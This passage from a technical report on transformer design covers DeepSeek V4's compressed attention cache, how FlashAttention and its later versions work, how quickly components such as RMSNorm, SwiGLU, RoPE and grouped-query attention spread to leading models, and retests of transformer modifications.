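Every head uses the same entries, as in Shazeer's multi-query attention, but each entry serves as both key and value, which reduces storage further. The design also resembles latent attention after absorption, except that V4 never rebuilds separate keys and values for each head, even in training. Raschka calls it "MLA-style" (after multi-head latent attention) because its entries are compact. He distinguishes latent attention, which makes each entry smaller, from the new methods, which reduce the number of entries.

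V4 uses each entry as both key and value and rotates its last 64 numbers according to the token's position, so the averaged values would contain the tokens' absolute positions. The model therefore rotates the last 64 numbers of each head's output back by the current token's position, which leaves only the distances between the current token and the others.

At a context of a million tokens, the larger model, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the cache at about 2% of the size of that in a typical grouped-query model with eight key-value heads. V4 stores most of each cache entry in 8 bits instead of 16, which alone cuts the cache's memory use by nearly half.

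*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes the cache's size as the product of three factors: the size of each entry, the number of entries stored for the text and the number of layers that keep their own entries. Its new design reduces the third factor. Some layers compute their own entries, some reuse an earlier layer's entries but make a new selection from them, and the rest reuse both the entries and the selection. Every layer still has its own queries and cache of recent tokens.

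The model also narrows the indexer's search in the upper half of its 40 layers. The first layer in that half that computes its own entries scans the whole text and marks the most promising blocks, for example 2,048 blocks of 8 positions. Later layers search only those 16,384 positions and choose 512. The computation for each new token therefore grows by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

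In another change, the upper 20 layers compute their long-range entries from the output of the 20th layer instead of from their own inputs. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip the upper half of the model, which nearly halves the computation needed to process a long prompt.

The table follows the cache per token through DeepSeek's models. The figures for V1 and V4-Flash come from the ratios in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

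| Model | Main way of saving memory | Cache per token, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | | about 389,000 |
| V2 | Latent attention | 69,120 |
| V3 | Latent attention | 70,272 |
| V4-Flash | Merged tokens, mostly 8-bit numbers | about 3,600 |
| V4.1-Flash | Entries shared between layers, 4-bit numbers | 890 |

The last two figures exclude the cache for recent tokens, which does not grow with the length of the text. For 131,072 tokens, the rest of V4.1-Flash's cache takes about 117 MB, compared with 9.2 GB for V3. Storing numbers in about 4.5 bits, including the scaling factors, instead of 16 accounts for a factor of about 3.5 in this 79-fold reduction.

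It is less clear how much these savings reduce quality. DeepSeek reports only marginal losses from the 4-bit cache and similar performance when the upper layers take their cache entries from the middle of the model. V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters and trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller cache. Merging tokens, unlike storing every token, can also remove details from the long-range cache by averaging them, and the model can then recover a detail only if an earlier layer has already passed it on.

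## FlashAttention: the same attention with less memory traffic

FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention but never writes the full table of scores to the chip's main memory. This makes attention several times faster and allows training on longer texts. It helps most in training and in reading a prompt, when the model processes many queries at once. It saves little in generation, because the table has only one row for each new token.

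### Why writing out the scores is slow

Nvidia's A100, the chip used in the first FlashAttention tests, has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which it reads at 1.5 to 2 trillion bytes per second. It also has 108 processors, each with 192 KB of on-chip memory. This on-chip memory is about ten times faster, at around 19 trillion bytes per second, but totals only about 20 MB.

In standard attention, the chip multiplies queries by keys and writes the scores to main memory. It then reads the scores back, applies softmax and writes out the weights. Finally, it reads the weights back and multiplies them by the values.

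For one attention head of width 128 and a text of 8,192 tokens, with two bytes per number, the queries, keys, values and outputs take 8.4 MB in total. The table of scores has 67 million entries and takes 134 MB, far more than fits on the chip. Writing and reading both the scores and the weights moves 537 MB, which takes 0.27 milliseconds at 2 trillion bytes per second. The matrix multiplications need only 0.11 milliseconds at the A100's top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so the chip spends most of its time moving numbers that it needs only briefly.

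### Softmax one block at a time

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for on-chip memory. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the sum of exponentials over the whole row of scores. In practice, computing the weights also requires the row's largest score. Software subtracts it from every score before taking exponentials, because even the exponential of 89 is too large for an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number. The subtraction divides every exponential by the same amount, so the weights don't change.

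The solution is to keep three running results for each query: the largest score so far, m; the sum of the exponentials, ℓ; and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials, o. They start at minus infinity, zero and zero. For each new block, with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, the chip computes

m′ = max(m, largest sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ.

The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the earlier results. Every term in the old sum has the form e^(s − m), and multiplying it by e^(m − m′) gives e^(s − m′), the value it would have had if the new maximum had been known from the start. After the last block, ℓ and o are therefore the full sums, and o/ℓ is the attention output.

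Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 1 in the first block and 3 and 0 in the second, and the four values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| After block | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 + e^(−1) = 1.368 | 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.368 × 1.368 + 1 + e^(−3) = 1.553 | 0.368 × 17.36 + 30 + 0.050 × 40 = 38.38 |

The output is 38.38/1.553 = 24.71. Applying softmax directly to (2, 1, 3, 0) gives weights of 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032, and the weighted average of the values is again 24.71.

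For a text of N tokens, a head of width d and on-chip memory that holds M numbers, standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers to and from main memory, while FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M. With d = 64 and M = 50,000, d²/M is about 0.08, so FlashAttention moves far fewer numbers, though its memory traffic still grows with the square of the text's length. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact attention method can improve on this order of growth for every size of on-chip memory.

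### Recomputing the weights in the backward pass

The backward pass of training, which calculates the gradients, reuses the attention weights from the forward pass, so standard attention keeps the whole table of weights in main memory until then.

FlashAttention discards the weights and recomputes them block by block from the queries and keys. It stores only one number per query, L = m + ln ℓ, to avoid repeating the running sums, since each weight equals e^(s − L). The first version stored m and ℓ separately. In the example, L is 3 + ln 1.553 = 3.440, so the score of 2 has a weight of e^(−1.440) = 0.237, as before. The gradient of softmax also contains a sum over the whole row, but this sum equals the dot product of the query's output and the gradient of that output, which are both short vectors.

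Recomputation adds arithmetic but saves time. Dao and colleagues measured the attention in GPT-2 medium on texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention used 13% more operations than standard attention, but it cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the total time for the forward and backward passes from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

### Online softmax and memory-efficient attention

FlashAttention's main ideas were older. Milakov and Gimelshein, at Nvidia, introduced the running maximum and sum in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018). They applied these to softmax alone, making it up to 1.3 times faster by saving one memory access per number. They also pointed out that partial results can be merged in any order, which lets many processors work on one row.

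Rabe and Staats at Google extended the method to attention in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (2021) and recomputed the weights in the backward pass. They credit Jang and colleagues with the 2019 idea of leaving the division until the end. For 16,384 tokens, Rabe and Staats's method reduced the extra memory attention needs by a factor of 59 in the forward pass and 32 when calculating gradients.

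But on Google's TPUv3 chips, it was about 13% slower than standard attention in the forward pass at that length, and 35% slower when also computing gradients. Rabe and Staats explain that standard attention already balances arithmetic and memory speed on those chips, so there was less time to save.

Dao and colleagues' main contribution was to reduce memory traffic as well as memory use. They put all the steps of attention into one kernel, a program that the chip runs as a single operation, so that the scores stay on the chip between steps. PyTorch, the usual tool for building models, did not give them enough control over memory, so they wrote the kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level programming language.

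### Faster training and longer texts

On eight A100s, Dao and colleagues trained BERT-large to a target accuracy in 17.4 minutes, compared with 20.0 for Nvidia's record-setting code. BERT's texts were only 512 tokens long, and that code was already highly optimized. The gains were larger for GPT-2, which they trained with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Code | GPT-2 small: days | Perplexity | GPT-2 medium: days | Perplexity |
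|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9.5 | 18.2 | 21.0 | 14.2 |
| Megatron-LM | 4.7 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| FlashAttention | 2.7 | 18.2 | 6.9 | 14.3 |

The paper's headline threefold speed-up is measured against Hugging Face, a popular but slower library. FlashAttention was about 1.7 times faster than Megatron-LM, Nvidia's optimized code.

FlashAttention's extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of the square of that length. It used up to 20 times less memory than other exact attention methods, and it could handle 64,000 tokens on a 40 GB chip, where all but one of the competing methods ran out of memory.

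Developers could use these savings to handle longer texts. GPT-2 small with a context of 4,000 tokens trained in 3.6 days and reached a perplexity of 17.5, which was faster and more accurate than the Megatron-LM model with 1,000 tokens. FlashAttention also let a transformer score above chance for the first time on Path-X, which tests whether a model can tell if a path connects two points in an image, read as a sequence of 16,000 pixels. The transformer scored 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. These improvements come from the longer input, since FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention when the length is equal.

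### A new version for each chip generation

The first version of FlashAttention reached only 30% to 50% of the A100's peak speed in its forward pass, while well-optimized matrix multiplication reaches 80% to 90%. Each later version addressed whatever was then leaving the matrix units idle.

| Version | Chip | Chip's peak, trillion operations per second | Best share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 312 | 50% |
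| 2 (2023) | A100 | 312 | 73% |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 989 | 75% |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 2,250 | 71% |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) does less arithmetic outside matrix multiplication by dividing by ℓ only once, at the end. The A100 does matrix multiplication 16 times faster than other arithmetic, so even a few other operations take substantial time. The first version gave each head of each text to one processor, which left processors idle when a batch held only a few long texts. Version 2 also divides each text among processors, an idea Dao credits to Phil Tillet. Within a processor, it splits the queries instead of the keys among groups of threads, so the groups no longer have to exchange partial results.

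FlashAttention sped up the training of whole models more on longer texts. For a GPT-style model with 2.7 billion parameters, it raised training speed per chip from 149 to 205 trillion operations per second on texts of 2,000 tokens, and from 80 to 225 on texts of 8,000 tokens. These speeds are somewhat overstated because they count masked pairs as if the chip had processed them.

**Version 3.** Version 2 reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. The H100 can load data, multiply matrices and calculate exponentials at the same time, but version 2 mostly did these tasks one after another. With heads of width 128, attention needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential. The H100 does exponentials about 256 times more slowly than matrix operations, so the exponentials take about half as long in total as the matrix multiplications.

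*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) overlaps softmax with matrix multiplication. While one group of threads calculates softmax for its block, another multiplies matrices for a different block, and then they swap. Other threads only load data. In one test, the full design ran at 661 trillion operations per second. Removing the overlap reduced the speed to 582 trillion, and removing the separate loading threads instead reduced it to 570 trillion.

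**Version 4.** The B200 more than doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but each of its processors still calculates only 16 exponentials per clock cycle. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys of width 128, the multiplications now take 1,024 cycles in total, and so do the exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) moves 10% to 25% of the exponentials to the ordinary arithmetic units, which approximate them with a polynomial. The approximation error is less than one fortieth of the error from rounding the result to 16 bits.

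Version 4 also skips most of the corrections by e^(m − m′). Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the softmax result, and the maximum is used only to prevent overflow. Version 4 therefore keeps the old maximum until a new score would make the exponentials more than 256 times larger. In the backward pass, where on-chip memory had become the bottleneck, pairs of processors now share data to reduce traffic to that memory.

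The best speed of attention rose sevenfold between versions 2 and 4, from 230 to 1,613 trillion operations per second. The chips' peak speed rose by about the same factor, so the new software kept attention from falling behind the hardware. More recent gains have been small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes an implementation that was 7.3% faster than version 4 on average across 24 cases, partly because it replaced the running maximum with a fixed number where it could. Hardware can also remove a bottleneck. The newer B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200, according to *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training.

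### Adoption without retraining

Because FlashAttention computes the same function from the same parameters, an engineer can add it to a trained model without further training. Converting a model to grouped-query attention takes further training and can reduce quality somewhat. A developer who tries FlashAttention risks only some engineering time and can return to the old code at any point.

Exact methods also take little compute to test. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) points out that validating mathematically equivalent code does not require a large training run, only enough hardware to check that it runs well at scale. Dao and colleagues did train models to demonstrate the speed-up, and Barnett estimates that this training took 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute for GPT-3.

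FlashAttention and standard attention give identical results in exact arithmetic, but their results can differ in practice because computers round numbers. With 16-bit inputs, FlashAttention has a smaller rounding error because it keeps intermediate results in 32 bits. Shah and colleagues measured a typical error of 0.00019, compared with 0.00032 for standard attention. In version 4's backward pass, the order of additions can vary between runs, so repeated training runs may differ slightly. A mode that fixes the order reaches up to 75% of the normal speed.

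FlashAttention is riskier at lower precision. In 8 bits, version 3's error was 0.0091, nearly 50 times higher than in 16 bits but 2.6 times lower than with a simpler 8-bit method. Shah and colleagues left the effect of low-precision attention on large training runs to future work, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) uses FlashAttention to analyse failures in low-precision training. The guarantee of unchanged quality therefore applies at the usual precision, and an 8-bit or 4-bit version needs its own training tests.

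### Harder competition for other designs

Before FlashAttention, the cost of standard attention was the main argument for approximate methods, which skip or compress some of the comparisons between tokens. Many of these reduced the arithmetic without saving time, because they ignored memory traffic. Dao and colleagues compared several on a set of tasks with texts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens:

| Method | Average score | Speed-up over standard attention |
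|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 59.3 | 1.0 |
| FlashAttention | 59.8 | 2.4 |
| Linear Attention | 59.6 | 2.3 |
| Performer | 58.9 | 1.8 |
| Linformer | 54.9 | 2.5 |

The methods in the first two rows compute the same function, so a difference of half a point means little here. Linear Attention did about as well as FlashAttention, but it no longer offered a speed advantage that would justify changing the model.

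Approximate methods can still be faster than FlashAttention on long texts. When Dao and colleagues timed attention alone, some approximate methods overtook the first version of FlashAttention between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Version 2 was roughly twice as fast on the same chip, which roughly doubles the length at which a method whose running time grows in proportion to length becomes faster. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, concludes that the FlashAttention family made exact attention competitive in speed with approximate methods. Exact attention's computation still grows quadratically at a million tokens, which is why DeepSeek and others went on to develop sparse attention.

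A new kind of attention now has to compete with code that specialists have tuned for each chip. Dao and colleagues listed two limitations of their approach: every variant of attention needed its own kernel, which took considerable engineering work, and that kernel might not carry over to another chip. FlashAttention-3, for example, does not work on the B200's generation of chips because Nvidia replaced the matrix instructions it relied on, according to PyTorch's developers.

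FlashAttention favours designs that don't change the calculation inside the kernel. RoPE rotates the queries and keys before the kernel starts, so it works with existing kernels. T5's position method changes the attention scores, so the kernel has to support it. Grouped-query attention needed only a change in how the kernel looks up keys and values. Dao tuned the block sizes by hand for each head width, so a model with an unusual width may run more slowly.

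Developers also tend to write fast code for popular designs. Zadouri and colleagues tested FlashAttention-4 with DeepSeek-V3's unusual head shape, in which the keys are wider than the values. They also worked with Nvidia to add some of their techniques to Nvidia's own library, whose newer releases are about as fast as FlashAttention-4. They wrote FlashAttention-4 in a Python-based language, which cut the time to compile a forward kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5. Other developers have built block-sparse attention on top of it without changing its core, so new variants may depend less on specialists than they did in 2022.

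## How fast each component spread

Most components took one to two and a half years to get from a first paper to a leading model. RMSNorm, rotary positions and SwiGLU then became standard within about a year of Meta releasing LLaMA in February 2023. But since 2024, developers have been using a wider range of attention designs.

### Three dates for each component

A component's adoption lag is the time from its first publication to its first use in a frontier model, meaning a model that was among the most capable or most compute-intensive at its release. The table also gives the period from which most newly documented language models used each component. Six of the eight publication dates come from Barnett's catalogue. It dates RoPE to 3 February 2021, two months before the preprint, presumably because of Su's blog posts.

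| Component | First published | First documented frontier model | Lag in months | In most new models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | September 2018 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 5 | about 2020 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | Gopher, December 2021 | 26 | 2023 |
| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 | never |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | PaLM, April 2022 | 26 | 2023 |
| RoPE | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 | 2023 |
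| FlashAttention | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 | unclear |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | late 2023 |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 | not so far |

Published accounts disagree about two entries, GPT-2 and PaLM. Xiong and colleagues list GPT-2 as a post-norm model, but OpenAI describes the pre-norm placement in its gpt-oss models as similar to GPT-2's. Some comparisons of model designs list PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, as having separate keys and values for every head, but the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists it with multi-query attention, SwiGLU and RoPE. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) confirms the multi-query attention, and its co-authors include PaLM's first author, Aakanksha Chowdhery.

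Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, adopted RMSNorm without the other new parts. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that the model used an older relative position method instead of RoPE.

The dates in the last column are rough because few developers documented large models in any one year. Of five widely discussed models from 2022 (Chinchilla, GPT-NeoX, PaLM, OPT and BLOOM), one used RMSNorm, one used SwiGLU and two used RoPE. In 2023, LLaMA, Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen and Yi used all three. FlashAttention has no date because it leaves the model unchanged, so developers can use it without reporting it.

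### Whether the lags shortened

After pre-norm, the lags in the table fall from more than two years to zero, but much of the fall comes from how the table measures them. PaLM was the first frontier model to use multi-query attention, SwiGLU and RoPE, so those three lags differ only because the components were published at different times.

Latent attention has a lag of zero because DeepSeek introduced it in the report on its own model, DeepSeek-V2. In Tan and colleagues' inventory, the first model from another developer to use it was MiniCPM3-4B, a small model from September 2024. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July 2025, 14 months after DeepSeek-V2.

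The two months for grouped-query attention are also misleading, because Meta probably chose the design before Google's paper on it appeared, or very soon after. The largest LLaMA model took about 21 days to train on 1.4 trillion tokens with 2,048 chips. At that speed, Llama 2's largest model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, would have taken about a month, before any fine-tuning or safety testing. The idea was also not entirely new, since multi-query attention was more than three years old by then.

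Llama 2 is also a doubtful example of a frontier model. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its largest version took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of what PaLM had taken 15 months earlier. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a much clearer example, and it came out 14 months after the grouped-query paper.

With these stricter dates, RoPE, grouped-query attention and latent attention each took 14 months. The exact match is a coincidence, but the three timings don't suggest that adoption has sped up since 2021. Some ideas spread faster. Meta researchers published a method for predicting several tokens ahead in April 2024, and DeepSeek used a version of it in V3 that December.

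The table also contains only components that succeeded. If a component from 2024 first reaches a frontier model in 2027, its lag will be about three years, but no table made in 2026 can include it. Recent lags therefore look shorter than they will once the slow cases are known.

The time each component took to reach general use has a similar problem. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE all became common in 2023, so their times are not independent of each other. Grouped-query attention, which took less than a year, is the only independent evidence that components began to spread faster.

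### LLaMA as a template

LLaMA's block contained no new component. Touvron and colleagues name GPT-3 as the inspiration for pre-norm, PaLM for SwiGLU and GPT-Neo for rotary positions. They took RMSNorm from Zhang and Sennrich. Their contribution was to combine these parts in models that performed well for their size and to release those models to researchers.

The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. The largest version, with 65 billion, beat PaLM on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores. Much of the gain came from training smaller models on more text, so these results are weak evidence about the individual components. But another developer could copy the whole design and expect it to work without testing each part.

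*TinyLlama* (2024) describes a small open model that follows Llama in using pre-norm and SwiGLU. Its feed-forward sublayer has 5,632 hidden units for vectors of 2,048 numbers, the size given by LLaMA's rule of rounding up to a multiple of 256. Researchers still use the design as a baseline. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports training experiments on "Llama-style" models with pre-norm, RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU. The two larger models use grouped-query attention, and the smallest uses full multi-head attention.

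Components that LLaMA left out spread less. PaLM computes its attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel from the same input, instead of one after the other. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) found that this arrangement performs as well as the usual one and processes tokens significantly faster, yet few models after LLaMA use it. LLaMA's influence is probably one reason, but another may be that the speed advantage depends on the hardware.

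Some developers adopted only part of the template. The Allen Institute for AI used RoPE and SwiGLU from its first OLMo model, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the institute switched to RMSNorm only with OLMo 2, more than five years after the RMSNorm paper.

DeepSeek-V3 became a template for large mixture-of-experts models. Raschka describes Kimi K2 as basically the same architecture with more experts and fewer attention heads. Its developers adopted latent attention as part of a complete design that had already worked at large scale, much as earlier developers had adopted SwiGLU from LLaMA. GLM-4.5 uses ordinary feed-forward sublayers in its first three blocks, a smaller detail copied from DeepSeek-V3.

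### Need, fit and fast code

Multi-query attention took the longest to spread, probably because few developers needed it in 2019. The need for its smaller cache grew as models got larger and more people used them. Shazeer tested it on models with about 200 million parameters. Pope and colleagues calculate that a model of PaLM's size with standard multi-head attention would need a 3-terabyte cache to serve 512 texts of 2,048 tokens at once, three times the size of its parameters. Multi-query attention, with the right division of work among chips, let them serve contexts up to 32 times longer.

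How fast a component spread also depended on how well it fit with the existing parts. RMSNorm, SwiGLU and RoPE fit easily into the block, whereas latent attention needs an extra key to work with RoPE. Tan and colleagues could classify the attention in 49 model releases since May 2024, and they list 11 of them with latent attention, including models that combine it with sparse attention.

SwiGLU and FlashAttention also took little compute to test. A component that helps only in very large models, or only on long texts, takes more.

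Grouped-query attention also had the advantage that engineers could convert a trained model to it with 5% of the model's original training. This probably mattered less for new models, since developers could include it from the start. Researchers have extended conversion to more radical changes. Tan and colleagues describe LightTransfer, which finds the layers of a trained model that depend least on distant tokens and limits those layers to nearby ones. Another method replaces attention throughout a model, then restores it one layer at a time to see which layers need it most. Most released models with mixed attention instead use a fixed pattern that the developers chose before training.

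FlashAttention spread through software libraries. *FlashAttention adoption*, a list kept by its developers, reports that PyTorch had built it into its core code within six months of release. LLaMA used an attention program from the xformers library, with a backward pass taken from FlashAttention. Shah and colleagues credit FlashAttention with helping to raise context lengths from 2,000–4,000 tokens in GPT-3 and OPT to 128,000 in GPT-4.

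Fast code for standard attention at first made unusual designs less attractive. PyTorch's FlexAttention reduces that disadvantage by letting researchers describe a change to the attention scores in a few lines and get a fast kernel for it. According to PyTorch, more than a thousand code repositories have adopted FlexAttention.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much compute researchers needed to develop the methods in leading open models. Barnett's catalogue, published in July 2025, covers 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. Only eight concern the architecture, and one of those is the transformer itself, so replacing its components accounted for a minority of the innovations in these two models. The other 28 concern data, numerical precision, the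 division of work among chips, scaling laws and the training procedure.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments of the original paper:

| Component | Compute in the original paper, in FLOP | Adoption lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 14 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 26 |
| SwiGLU | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 26 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 9 |
| Grouped-query attention | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2 |
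| Latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0 |

The inventions tested with the least compute did not spread fastest. DeepSeek's experiments on latent attention used about half the training compute of GPT-3 and more than 1,600 times as much as the original work on RoPE. A component tested at large scale leaves less for the next developer to check, which may partly explain the shorter lags at the bottom of the table. But the components there are also the most recent, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of scale from the effect of recency. Barnett notes that proving a method at scale often takes follow-up work that the catalogue does not count.

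Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. Among the rest, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of researchers' hardware grew by a factor of 2.1 a year, while computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3. Researchers were therefore spending more on experiments as well as benefiting from cheaper chips.

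Barnett then asked which innovations a legal limit on compute would still have allowed. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. However, this calculation weights every innovation equally, and the allowed half could account for more or less than half of the total benefit.

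The totals leave out failed experiments, which are common, and everything closed laboratories invented but did not publish, so they are lower bounds on the compute researchers used. However, researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments. If the trends continued to 2028, the median innovation that requires training would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Much of this research would then be out of reach for small groups. Academic groups produced seven of the 36 innovations, including RMSNorm and FlashAttention.

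### Attention designs diversified

After 2023, models became more alike in their normalization, position signals and feed-forward sublayers, but more varied in their attention. Tan and colleagues collected 59 releases from 14 model families, spanning October 2022 to 22 September 2026, and classified the attention in all but Kimi k1.5, whose developers did not disclose enough about it.

| Period | Releases classified | One kind of attention | A mixture |
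|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 10 | 17 |

The individual entries show earlier agreement on grouped-query attention, which three of the four releases in the second half of 2023 used in at least some sizes. The first Qwen model, from September 2023, is the last in the inventory with separate keys and values for every head throughout. OLMo 2, which is not in the inventory, still had them in January 2025. In 2026, only 4 of 27 releases used ordinary grouped-query attention in every attention layer, though many of the mixtures use it in some layers.

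The label "mixture" is broad enough to include Gemma 2, which only alternates full attention with sliding-window attention. In 15 of the 26 mixtures, some layers replace attention with a running memory, which departs further from the 2017 design. Six of these 15 are from 2024 and 2025, and nine are from 2026.

Six of those nine belong to the Qwen family, which makes up 10 of the 59 releases. Alibaba develops Qwen and also employs Tan and colleagues. But the trend does not depend on Qwen. If each of the 14 families counts once, by its latest release, nine use a mixture and four do not. The remaining family, GLM, released one model of each kind in August 2026.

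The inventory dates some models later than their first release. It lists MiniMax-M2 under May 2026, but Raschka described it in an article last updated that April. Moving it to the earlier period would slightly raise the share of mixtures in 2026.

Some model families also changed their attention design more than once. MiniMax switched from a running memory in most layers to full attention, and then to sparse attention in 57 of M3's 60 layers. MiniCPM, a family of small models, used latent attention in 2024 and sparse attention in 2025. It combined sparse attention with a running memory in February 2026 and returned to ordinary grouped-query attention that September.

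Tan and colleagues also examined 11 open-weight models that scored highly on an index of capability benchmarks on 22 September 2026. Nine mixed different kinds of attention, K2-Horizon used grouped-query attention in every layer, and GLM-5.3 used one kind of sparse attention. All 11 kept at least some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens. The models differ in size, data and training, so their scores do not show which kind of attention works best.

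The other parts are not fully standardized either. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) tests how design choices, including normalization, grouped-query attention and sliding windows, affect the extension of a model to longer texts. It includes these three because they differ across major recent releases. Position signals have also changed in some models. Command A, for example, uses RoPE only in its sliding-window layers, which make up three of every four. But *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) still found RoPE to be the standard choice.

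### What closed laboratories disclose

Google described PaLM's architecture in detail in 2022, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since published little about the design of their most capable models. The adoption dates after 2022 therefore come mostly from open-weight models. If a closed laboratory used a published component earlier without disclosing it, the true lag is shorter than the table shows. A laboratory may also have used a component before anyone published it, and a lag counted from publication leaves out that earlier use.

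OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released with their weights in August 2025, give some idea of what one of these companies uses. They have pre-norm, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, RoPE extended with YaRN, and grouped-query attention with 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. OpenAI trained them with FlashAttention. Every second layer limits attention to 128 tokens, a pattern OpenAI traces to GPT-3. The models therefore contain every main component in current use from the table of adoption dates except latent attention. Raschka thinks they are probably custom designs for open release and not copies of GPT-4, so they may not match OpenAI's commercial models.

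Grok 2.5 is better evidence about commercial systems because it was the main production model of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024. When xAI released the weights in 2025, Raschka found a fairly standard architecture with 270 billion parameters. Its eight large experts follow an older style than the many small experts in DeepSeek-V3, and an extra SwiGLU module processes every token. This suggests that at least one closed lab used much the same components as open developers, but the weights do not show when xAI adopted each one.

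## How much efficiency the components added

The new components did little to reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss or score. Estimates of their combined efficiency gain range from 1.3 to about 4 times, and the highest includes changes to the optimizer and initialization. Replacing recurrent networks with the transformer improved efficiency far more, and better training data probably did too. But FLOP counts don't measure stability, memory use or speed, which were the reasons for adopting several of these components.

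### Retesting modifications in one codebase

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but developers used few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. They rebuilt the modifications in the code Google had used for T5 and compared each with the same 223-million-parameter baseline. The baseline already used pre-norm, which they said every implementation at the time had adopted. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens with the same settings and, where they could, kept either its parameter count or its number of operations close to the baseline's.

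Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the baseline. Five of those 15 were gated feed-forward layers.

| Variant | Parameters, millions | Steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
| GeGLU | 223 | 3.55 | 1.792 | 75.96 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| Mixture of experts | 648 | 3.20 | 1.785 | 74.55 |
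| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 |

(The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts that sends each token to a single expert. The Universal Transformer runs one block over and over.)

Most of the successful changes either were minor, like SwiGLU and RMSNorm, or made the model larger or slower. Researchers had invented the rest in this same codebase.

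Narang and colleagues considered several reasons why the other changes failed. They doubted that the code was to blame, since one of the transformer's inventors had written it and it had produced leading results. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and the six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

Inadequate tuning is harder to rule out. Narang and colleagues deliberately kept the settings fixed, arguing that a useful improvement should not depend on special settings. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, compared with 2.182 for the baseline after the same number of steps. They concluded that many modifications probably don't transfer from one implementation to another. One case study can't show that tuning would have failed for the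 other variants, but a developer choosing parts for an expensive training run must also judge them without full tuning, because tuning every candidate costs too much.

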